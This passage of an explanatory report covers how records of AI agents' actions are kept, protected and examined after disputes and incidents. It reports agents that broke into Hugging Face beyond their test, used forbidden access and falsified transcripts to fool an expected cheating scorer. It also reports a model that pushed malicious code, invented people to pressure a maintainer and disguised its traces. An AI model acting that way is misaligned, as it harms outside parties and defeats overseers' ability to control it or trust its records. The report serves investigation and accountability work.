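| Vendor | 10:05:01.0 | Model requests quantity 400 | Trace T1, request R7 |
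| Wholesaler | 10:05:03.0 | Order sent, quantity 400 | Trace T1, request R7, order P118 |
| Supplier | 10:06:33.5 | Order received, quantity 4,000 | Trace T1, order P118 |

The wholesaler argues that the supplier's entry must be for a different order, since it is 90 seconds later, or that the supplier added the zero.

The identifiers T1 and P118 connect the entries, but they don't completely rule out a second message. Software often reuses an order number when it retries so that the supplier doesn't book the order twice. A retry after 90 seconds would produce much the same entries.

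The clocks settle that point. The wholesaler's software logged the supplier's receipt at 10:05:05.0, while the supplier's system logged sending it at 10:06:34.5. A receipt can't arrive before the supplier has sent it, so the clocks must differ. The size of the error follows from the two journeys:

- Order: 10:06:33.5 − 10:05:03.0 = 90.5 seconds
- Receipt: 10:06:34.5 − 10:05:05.0 = 89.5 seconds
- Clock difference: (90.5 + 89.5) ÷ 2 = 90 seconds

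Travel time lengthens the first figure and shortens the second, so averaging the two figures cancels it out if both journeys took equally long. The two journeys took one second in total, so the average can be wrong by at most half a second. According to the corrected times, the supplier received the order about half a second after the wholesaler sent it. The vendor's clock roughly agrees with the wholesaler's, so the supplier's was probably fast. Since these times come from the two companies in dispute, an investigator should check whether other orders that morning show the same 90-second difference.

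The supplier proves that the wholesaler ordered 4,000 pumps by producing the order with the wholesaler's valid signature, which the supplier couldn't have forged. The wholesaler can't substitute a newly signed order for 400, because the new order's hash wouldn't match the one in the receipt. The wholesaler's log therefore has the wrong quantity for the order it sent. The wholesaler's software had copied that quantity from the model's request before the unit conversion.

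Under the full AP2 procedure, this result would be slightly weaker. The seller writes the checkout, so the signatures would prove that both sides accepted 4,000 but not which side first wrote that figure.

The vendor's log and the wholesaler's log both show the model requesting 400. The wholesaler's copy is believable because a log showing 4,000 would have helped the wholesaler more. The number must have changed inside the wholesaler's software.

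It is still unclear whether the software made a mistake, because the model's request had no unit. If the tool's description gave the quantity in single pumps, the software was wrong to multiply by ten. If it gave the quantity in boxes of ten, the model should have requested 40, and the software correctly converted 400 boxes into 4,000 pumps. All three logs would be identical in both cases, so only the tool's description as it was on 1 March could settle this. The vendor deleted its copy on 31 March, and the wholesaler could have edited its own without detection unless it had deposited a hash of the description before the dispute.

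The logs also aren't enough to determine whether the supplier should have questioned an order ten times larger than the wholesaler needed. That depends on the contract, the law and what the supplier knew about its customer.

### Whether agreement can replace a master copy

Some designers would rather not have a single authoritative record. They argue that one master copy leaves everyone dependent on whoever holds it. Companies with opposing interests would have to cooperate to falsify several independent records consistently. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is close to this view, since no central component matches the parties' records and the outside services' records corroborate the rest.

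Suppose two systems each record the wrong quantity once in 100 orders, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong about once in 10,000 orders, and even then they will rarely record the same wrong number. But if the second system copies the first, both will be wrong once in 100 orders and will always agree.

The pump order is a good test because most of the records agree on the wrong number. The vendor's log, the wholesaler's log and the agent's closing message all give the quantity as 400, as would any copy of the wholesaler's log in an outside archive. Only the supplier's log has 4,000. Counting an archived copy, a majority vote would go against the supplier by four to one. But those four records all took their number from the model's request, so while they are good evidence of that request, they are not evidence of what the wholesaler sent.

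An investigator should therefore count capture points instead of copies, by asking which program first recorded each value and where that program got it. In Dai and colleagues' experiment with a falsified software test, every log downstream of the scaffolding would have shown that the test had passed, however many logs there were. Separate capture points can also share an error. If the wholesaler and the supplier both read the pack size from the same faulty product list, their logs will match but both will be wrong.

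Limits that apply across several purchases are also hard to enforce with independent records. Suppose a buyer authorises 20,000 euros in total and the agent spends 15,000 with each of two suppliers. Each supplier's record agrees with the wholesaler's record of that order, but neither supplier can see that the agent has exceeded the total. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an authorisation unless it has received a rejection receipt for the first attempt, but this rule works only if the agent follows it, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. In September, EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, proposed a shared service where the companies involved in a payment could register and look up what the consumer had authorised, including cumulative budgets. The proposal is only a draft framework, but it would reintroduce a common record for the information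 that separate records can't supply.

When something passes between companies with opposing interests, matching records from both are better evidence than a master copy held by one. For example, no custodian had to vouch for the signed order for 4,000 pumps. But approvals and unit conversions are recorded at only one point, so copies of those records still need to be deposited with an outside party.

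## Setting retention, access and privacy

Depositing copies with an outside party protects the evidence, but each copy also contains personal information. An approval includes a manager's name, and the emails around one pump order can involve employees of two companies who never chose to deal with an agent. The wholesaler has to decide how long to keep each part of the record and who may read it. Keeping the record longer helps an investigator but exposes more people if it leaks.

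### What a full record reveals

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to an agent's reasoning, browser history and prompts, and they acknowledge that this material can be sensitive. Even a purchasing agent collects a lot of it. For example, a supplier's sales representative might email a delivery date, include his mobile number and mention that he will be in hospital next week. The log would contain the whole email, even though the agent needs only the date.

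An agent that works through a browser may log screenshots, which capture whatever else is on the screen, such as a bank balance or a colleague's message. Delivery addresses and calendar entries reveal where people were. Timestamps on the buyer's instructions show when the buyer was working, so a manager could use the log to monitor staff. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance.

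Records can also be used in disputes unrelated to why someone kept them. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) summarises a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. In one case, a teenager had sued four social media companies over addiction and his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In it, he had repeated his father's remark about a possible settlement.

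### Working out a retention period

A record has to last until somebody discovers the harm and acts on it. Vendors often delete their copies much sooner. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives a 30-day retention limit for API inputs and outputs, which was still the usual limit in late 2026. The AI Act's minimum retention period for high-risk systems is six months.

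Suppose someone discovers the harm on day 200:

| Retention period | State of the log on day 200 |
|---|---|
| None | It never existed |
| 30 days | Gone for 170 days |
| 183 days | Gone for 17 days |
| 425 days | 225 days left |
| 1,550 days | 1,350 days left |

The last two periods come from a calculation for the pump order, but product liability law is a useful starting point because it limits how late a claim can arrive. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has three years to sue, starting when that person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The overall limit is ten years, or 25 if an injury takes a long time to appear.

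The ten years run from the day the product reached the market, not from the day the agent caused the damage. If a vendor launches an agent in January 2027 and it deletes a family's photographs in January 2030, the ten years end in January 2037, so a log of the deletion is useful for such a claim for at most seven years. If the family discovers the loss 200 days after the deletion and knows at once what went wrong and who is responsible, it has three years from that day to bring a claim, which is about three and a half years after the deletion. A substantial modification of the product restarts the ten years, so the vendor should also record the date of each major version.

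The pump order is outside this law, because only natural persons can claim and damage to property used exclusively for business doesn't count. Its deadline depends on the contract and national law. The wholesaler can use a similar calculation:

retention period = time to discovery + time to sue + margin

If the wholesaler counts its stock once a year, a mistake could stay hidden for 365 days. If the supplier then has three years to sue, and news of the lawsuit takes another 90 days to arrive, the total is 365 + 1,095 + 90 = 1,550 days, or about four and a quarter years.

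Keeping everything for that long would be excessive. A 1,550-day log contains about 52 times as many days of people's messages as a 30-day log, and a thief could take all of them at once. If each company can require the other to preserve records, most of the content only has to last until somebody discovers the problem and sends a notice. Allowing 365 days for discovery and 60 days for the notice gives 425 days.

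The wholesaler could therefore keep prompts, emails and screenshots for 425 days, and the order details, approvals, unit conversions, tool descriptions and hashes for the full 1,550 days. The drawback is that a company that complained after two years would find much of the context gone. More frequent checks would reduce the need for long retention. With a monthly stock count, keeping the prompts, emails and screenshots for three months would be enough.

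### Agreements to store nothing

Some business customers have an agreement that the vendor will store none of their content. OpenAI calls this Zero Data Retention and says it never logs these customers' inputs or outputs. This protects privacy better than any limit on access, because the vendor holds no content that anyone could steal or obtain by court order.

It also removes a second source of evidence about what the model produced. In the pump case, the vendor's log confirmed that the model had requested 400. Without that log, the supplier would have only the wholesaler's word. Asking the vendor to preserve its record would achieve nothing, even if the wholesaler asked on the day of the order.

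The reasoning trace would usually be lost too, except for the encrypted copy that Anthropic's customers receive. Before signing a contract, a customer should ask whether Anthropic could and would decrypt that copy later.

A better solution would be for the vendor to sign a hash of each request and response and return the signature without storing anything. The wholesaler would keep the signature with its own copy of the content. It could then prove that the model had requested 400, and the vendor would have no content to leak. A deployer would probably have to negotiate for this. The vendor should also number the signatures, so that the wholesaler can't hide an awkward response without leaving a gap.

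### The New York Times and OpenAI's chat logs

A copyright lawsuit has tested how far a court can override a vendor's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was deleting some of those logs, partly because users had asked it to.

In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI didn't say that it would. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested or a privacy law required their deletion.

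The court order applied to most ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers, including companies with no connection to the lawsuit. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or to customers with a no-storage agreement. If the wholesaler's agent had used OpenAI's API that June, OpenAI would have had to keep the log of the agent's orders in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. The wholesaler would have faced the privacy risk of long retention without being able to use the record easily.

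OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. In October the company said it was still storing some data from April to September. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, explain that the agreed terms excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. This is good advice for deployers too, because a company that can only keep or delete everything has little room to propose a narrower order to a judge.

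The parties also fought over which logs the publishers could see. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers eventually accepted a sample of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI had drawn the sample at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024, and that it contained no chats from business or API customers.

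OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, and Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025. OpenAI (2025) objected that the conversations were private and cited research on the failure of anonymisation. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists the safeguards he considered adequate: the reduction from billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting disclosure to outsiders.

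In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers asked for sanctions again in July (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs and made tens of billions of chats unsearchable by compressing them. They also say that more than a million conversations in the agreed sample disappeared because OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order.

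OpenAI's spokesperson called these allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), and said the company was defending its users' privacy. OpenAI's timeline of the case, which runs to the end of October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion.

If the publishers are right about the compression, a log can last for its whole retention period and still be useless. A contract should therefore also state how quickly the vendor must find and produce an entry. Deletion can bias the remaining evidence too. The publishers say OpenAI's replacements for the missing conversations left too few in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web, and those conversations were the most likely to involve their articles.

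### Notes made with Claude

A vendor's short retention period doesn't protect copies that users keep. Bradley Heppner, a US executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude in 2025 to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. The agents didn't get the documents from Anthropic, so a no-storage agreement would not have kept the documents from the government.

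Heppner argued that the documents were confidential because he had prepared them to discuss with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected this argument in *Memorandum* (2026). Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. His lawyers also hadn't asked him to use Claude, and Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if they had.

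Other courts have been more protective. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* explains that in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan treated AI platforms as "tools, not persons", so a plaintiff without a lawyer did not lose protection for her litigation materials by using one. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) lists *Morgan v. V2X* as another protective ruling. Until higher courts settle the question, a manager at the wholesaler shouldn't ask an agent how to argue the pump dispute unless the company's lawyer directs them to. The company should also keep notes on how to argue the dispute separate from the action record, which it may have to hand over.

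### Erasing personal data from a tamper-evident record

EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep them no longer than necessary. People can also ask a company to erase data about them, but the company can refuse if, for example, it needs the data for a legal claim or another law requires it to keep them. The sales representative probably couldn't make the wholesaler erase a disputed order, but he would have a much stronger case for erasing the news about his hospital stay.

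A hash chain can still be verified after an email is deleted if the chain covers only the email's hash, but anyone who can guess the email's content can confirm the guess by hashing it. Suppose an entry is just the representative's phone number, with nine unknown digits. A computer that tests ten million numbers a second would get through all billion possibilities in 100 seconds, so the hash would still identify him after the wholesaler had deleted the number.

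A random value in each entry prevents such guessing only if the wholesaler deletes that value along with the content. With a 16-byte value, an attacker would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ possibilities for each guess at the number. The entry's time and type remain in the log and may still reveal something. The wholesaler can't prove what a deleted email said, so it should check for a dispute before erasing anything.

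Another method is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. This is useful for backups and outside archives, where finding every copy of an email would be slow. But the encrypted data need a backup of their key, and they remain readable until every copy of the key is destroyed. Destroying the key also doesn't delete text that somebody has already decrypted and saved.

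If the buyer and the representative exchange emails, destroying one person's key could remove evidence the other needs, while keeping the other's key could leave the message readable. It is better to encrypt each message with its own key and decide case by case whether to destroy it. To prevent the wholesaler from destroying evidence and calling it a privacy request, two people should approve the destruction of a key, and the log should record the date and reason.

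Redaction hides parts of a copy and leaves the original intact, but it can easily hide too much. In December 2025 OpenAI gave the publishers its 20 million conversations after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. According to News Plaintiffs, Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and described the data as unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January, but the publishers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

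Redaction can also hide too little. Removing the representative's name from his email wouldn't hide his identity from a colleague who knew he was in hospital that week. Free text contains many such clues, and no redaction tool can account for everything its readers already know.

A redacted copy creates a second problem because its hash no longer matches the original's. The wholesaler can avoid this by hashing each field separately, together with a different random value for each, and then hashing the results together. To show the supplier an approval without the manager's name, the wholesaler would reveal the quantity and time but give only a hash for the name. The supplier could still check the visible fields against the deposited hash, but would have to take the wholesaler's word that the hidden field contained nothing relevant, unless an independent expert looked at it.

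### Which custodian exposes people most

A vendor's archive is the biggest privacy risk if it keeps readable content for a long time, because it holds the records of many unrelated customers. The New York Times case shows how a lawsuit between other companies can reach such an archive. Police can also request these records. According to TechSpot, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, which is a tiny share of its users but more than four times as many as a year earlier.

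The most direct way to protect privacy is to collect less data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticized OpenAI on this point in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. His criticism is fair for consumer chats, but it applies only partly to agents that spend money, because someone needs a record if a payment is wrong.

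The deployer's log affects fewer people, but those who can read it know the people it records. A buyer's manager at the wholesaler might care when the buyer started work, while a stranger at a model company is unlikely to. A small deployer may also protect its log less well than a large vendor would.

An outside archive that holds full copies carries some of both risks. Sealed copies and hashes with random values expose far less, so privacy is another reason for the wholesaler to deposit hashes and seal only the entries that nobody else has.

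### Who should be able to read what

A full log suits very few readers. The separate views that *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes would all refer to the same action identifier and source record. For the pump order, they could look like this:

| Role | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Their instructions, the resulting orders and what they can still cancel | No colleagues' tasks |
| Buyer's manager | Approvals and spending totals | No record of working times or private messages |
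| Staff running the agent | Current errors, blocked orders and requests for help | No message content |
| Engineer | Detailed steps, errors and system state for a failed task | Names masked; access expires after the repair |
| Auditor | Permissions, rule versions and approvals, with a sample of full records | No unrelated emails |
| Supplier | The order, its confirmation and disputed entries | No prices from other suppliers |
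| Outsider named in the record | The action involving them, who authorised it, who is responsible and how to correct it | No one else's data |
| Investigator | Everything about the disputed order, including the original text | Other orders only if a court or both companies agree |

Splitting access this way fails if an administrator can quietly open every view. The system should log each time someone reads the full record, and someone other than the administrator should review those entries. Somebody also has to be able to grant access quickly in an emergency, or staff will share passwords to get around the rules.

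The outsider is least likely to use these rights because they may not know that an agent was involved or which action to ask about. The wholesaler can help by putting an action identifier and a contact address in every email the agent sends. The sales representative could then quote the identifier when he asks for the note about his hospital stay to be removed, and nobody would have to search his other messages to find it.

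## Preserving and examining the record after an incident

When the 4,000 pumps arrive on 20 March, the wholesaler has 11 days before the vendor deletes its log of the order. Nobody knows yet what went wrong, so the wholesaler has to save even material that may turn out to be irrelevant before anyone starts fixing things.

### The steps, in order

1. Stop automatic deletion. The wholesaler suspends deletion in its own systems and asks the vendor, the supplier and any outside archive to do the same. The request should give the session identifier, the order number and the dates, because a vendor can't search its logs for "the pump problem".
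2. Copy the records at every capture point. Here that means the model service, the wholesaler's software, its approval system and the supplier's order book. The list that Ezell and colleagues drew up is a good guide to what to copy.
3. Pin down the model version and settings. The wholesaler saves the system prompt, the tool descriptions and its own code as they were on 1 March, and asks the vendor to keep that version of the model.
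4. Write down who handled each copy. The note should include who made the copy, when, from which system, its hash and everyone who has had it since. Analysts should work on a duplicate.
5. Rebuild the sequence, using shared identifiers and corrected clocks.
6. Test rival explanations. For each one that fits the facts, look for an entry that would contradict it.

Stopping the harm can conflict with saving the evidence. On 5 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken over a server that supplied software to its research machines. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The replacement server started empty, so anything the agents had left on the old one could survive only in the preserved copy.

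The record should also include the decisions people made. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping approvals, escalation routes and documented safeguards along with the technical logs. For example, after a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm on 27 June, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, and a log of the agents' actions would not contain that advice.

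Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Whoever answers complaints at the wholesaler therefore needs to know how to stop logs from being deleted. That hold must also last, because a lawsuit can come months after an incident. California sued OpenAI four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, about three months after a 30-day log would have been deleted.

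No custodian can complete all six steps alone:

| Step | Vendor | Wholesaler | Outside custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop deletion | Its own logs | Its own logs | Whatever it holds |
| Copy records | Model's input, reasoning and output | Instruction, approval and order as sent | Copies already deposited |
| Pin down version and settings | The model itself | Prompts, tool descriptions and its own code | No |
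| Note who handled copies | Its own copies | Its own copies | Its own copies, with more credibility |
| Rebuild the sequence | Up to the model's request | From the instruction to the order as sent | Only with full, readable copies |
| Test explanations | How the model behaves | Its software, and the model while it is still available | No |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account. The two cases were connected because Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same storage account and an OpenAI server name in its own investigation.

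Hugging Face still lacked the record of what the agents had done. Ticong (2026) reported on 27 July, in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had publicly asked OpenAI for the traces on X.

Two days later OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research who was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

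OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

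The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Both organisations then checked these and found that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the researchers' third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler, broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300. It also supplied 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board, which METR decoded into more than 70,000 messages and files.

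METR could measure what was missing because it had two records. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. It found the action for 93 of them and linked six more to agents whose transcripts it had. METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that gaps in those transcripts reduced coverage to a little over 90%. If OpenAI had invited the researchers only once, they would have had to judge the case on less than a third of the evidence.

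### What METR could and couldn't establish

METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated through the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

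Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. METR also couldn't rule out changes to the message board, because agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting it by 19 July and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks tampering with the board is unlikely, but an earlier copy would have removed the doubt.

The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them all in the time available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 100 and 10:10 at entry 200, METR would place entry 130 at 10:03. In about 139,000 test cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

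More seriously, agents falsified part of the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls where the command or its result isn't what it appears to be. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but subtler ones would be harder to spot. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, though OpenAI had never set up such a check. Agents may therefore have a motive to falsify a record whenever they expect someone to grade them on it.

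Some agents also edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism recorded. METR found no case in which an agent successfully rewrote earlier entries. This is good evidence for recording outside the agent's reach, and also shows that the point where tool results enter the record needs the same protection.

METR had too much material to read, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR admits that it might not have noticed if the model had lied. Another company's model would have been a better choice, at least as a check, if OpenAI had let METR share the transcripts with that company.

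METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It says this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Its researchers also didn't have free access to the evidence once they left the premises. According to a footnote, they couldn't confirm which agent had assigned one task because they were off-site when they added that detail.

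### When the tester held the record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own that month, but it ran the agents itself and held the transcripts. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs without needing anyone's permission and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer.

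When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An investigator with only the public page could have been misled, but AISI could compare the page with the agent's transcript. AISI later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. Somebody should also make a copy before this kind of cleanup.

AISI held the record but was not neutral. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and some of its instructions had wrongly led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules. AISI disclosed both facts and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

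Anthropic, the vendor, examined the same runs and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day AISI published its own investigation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better, with improved training and awareness of being tested as the possible reasons. If only one of them had held the transcripts, the public would probably have heard only one explanation.

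### Why a rerun may not reproduce the incident

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. If every rerun had the same 9-in-43 chance, five reruns would show no unsanctioned actions about 31% of the time, since (34/43)⁵ ≈ 0.31. An investigator would need about 128 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, something that happened in only one of the 43 runs. These figures are rough because AISI's runs weren't identical, and some agents found and used material that others had left online.

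The surroundings also change. The supplier's stock on 8 April isn't what it was on 1 March, and a rerun of one agent from the Hugging Face case wouldn't have hundreds of others to communicate with. The model may also be unavailable. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so METR couldn't query it. This was a sensible safety measure, but it meant the investigators had to rely on the original transcripts.

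A rerun is more useful for testing an explanation. The investigator replays the recorded task up to the decision, changes one detail and compares the results. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test whether this explained the upload, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet.

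*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AISI, 2026) examined how alignment failures, in which a model doesn't reliably act as intended, had contributed to the July incident. AISI's researchers ran experiments in simulated versions of the original test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for this. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. Its stated belief that the people were simulated is therefore a weak explanation for the attacks, even though it appears in the reasoning trace.

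An investigator could replay the pump order request 100 times with a tool description that defines the quantity in single pumps, and 100 times with one that defines it in boxes of ten. If the order quantity is 400 in both sets, the model probably ignores the unit. The wholesaler could run this test itself, but only while the vendor still offers that version of the model.

### Assessors inside AI companies

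In late 2026 two vendors gave outsiders more permanent access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

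The main benefit is that a vendor has to search its records while someone else watches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example from before these arrangements. In July, the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude reached real systems during tests, and reported three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

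But the vendor keeps custody of the record the assessors read and can still delete it, and the announced terms don't give an injured company a copy. Delay is a particular problem when several companies hold parts of the evidence. If a vendor postpones a report by six weeks, another company that keeps its logs for 30 days could delete them before anyone there learns that they matter. Any agreement to delay publication should therefore allow immediate notice to the companies affected. None of this would help with the pump order, which is too small to interest an embedded assessor.

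### What the reporting laws require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but not near misses. Sidhu and colleagues explain that serious incidents are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report infrastructure disruptions within two days, deaths within ten days and other serious incidents within 15 days.

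California's SB 53 covers developers of the most capable models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
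- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last kind requires no actual harm, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition. An earlier version would have applied only to disasters that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage.

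Even the Hugging Face break-in does not clearly fall under these laws. It injured nobody, so only the deception category of the state definition seems plausible, but the agents' stated reason for falsifying transcripts was to fool a scorer, not people. Europe's reporting rules may not cover a model that OpenAI used only internally, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

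A duty to report an incident does not necessarily include a duty to preserve the logs. Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring preservation. It bars a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes before it has told the authorities. Article 21 lets an authority demand a high-risk system's logs if the provider controls them. The incident-reporting duties in California and New York require an account of what happened, but not the underlying logs. None of these rules would require the pump vendor to keep its log past 31 March.

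### A public investigator with power to take records

METR has proposed independent investigations that go further than the one it carried out at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish what the agents did and whether they deceived anyone, then look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The OpenAI investigation covered most of the first step and none of the second. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could provide the basic facts sooner.

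That proposal still needs the company's consent. Some critics of METR's terms want a law that would force companies to submit to a neutral investigator after a severe enough incident, as airlines must after a crash. The case for this is strong, because an investigator with legal powers could choose its own questions and dates without worrying about being invited back. It could also collect records from every company involved, so Hugging Face wouldn't have had to ask for evidence on social media.

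However, few people outside the AI companies could interpret 1,300 transcripts of this length, and METR needed a great deal of free computing from the company it was investigating. A public archive of agents' reasoning would also contain trade secrets and attack methods. And the body has to be separate from any government testing programme, because AISI's incident shows that a public tester can itself be under investigation.

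The most useful power would be to order every company that holds part of the record to stop deleting it, within hours of the incident and before anyone has decided who was at fault. Such an order is much less burdensome than seizing data and exposes nothing new to outsiders. Authorities could then reserve taking copies for incidents serious enough to justify public custody.

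## Getting the record accepted as evidence in court

Even if every company saves its logs of the pump order, a court may not accept them. Four questions can come up, and a log can pass some of them and fail others:

1. Is the log what the party producing it says it is? Lawyers call this authentication.
2. Is it hearsay, meaning a statement that someone made outside court and that a party offers as proof that the statement is true?
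3. Was the system that produced it reliable?
4. How much weight does it deserve?

The US federal rules separate these questions fairly clearly. They could matter to the wholesaler if its vendor is American and the contract sends disputes to a US court. Courts in most of continental Europe exclude much less evidence and would focus on how much weight to give the record.

Suppose the wholesaler sues the vendor in a US federal court. The wholesaler argues that the tool's description gave the quantity in boxes of ten, so the model should have requested 40, not 400. Its main evidence is its own log, which contains the request and the tool's description as it was on 1 March.

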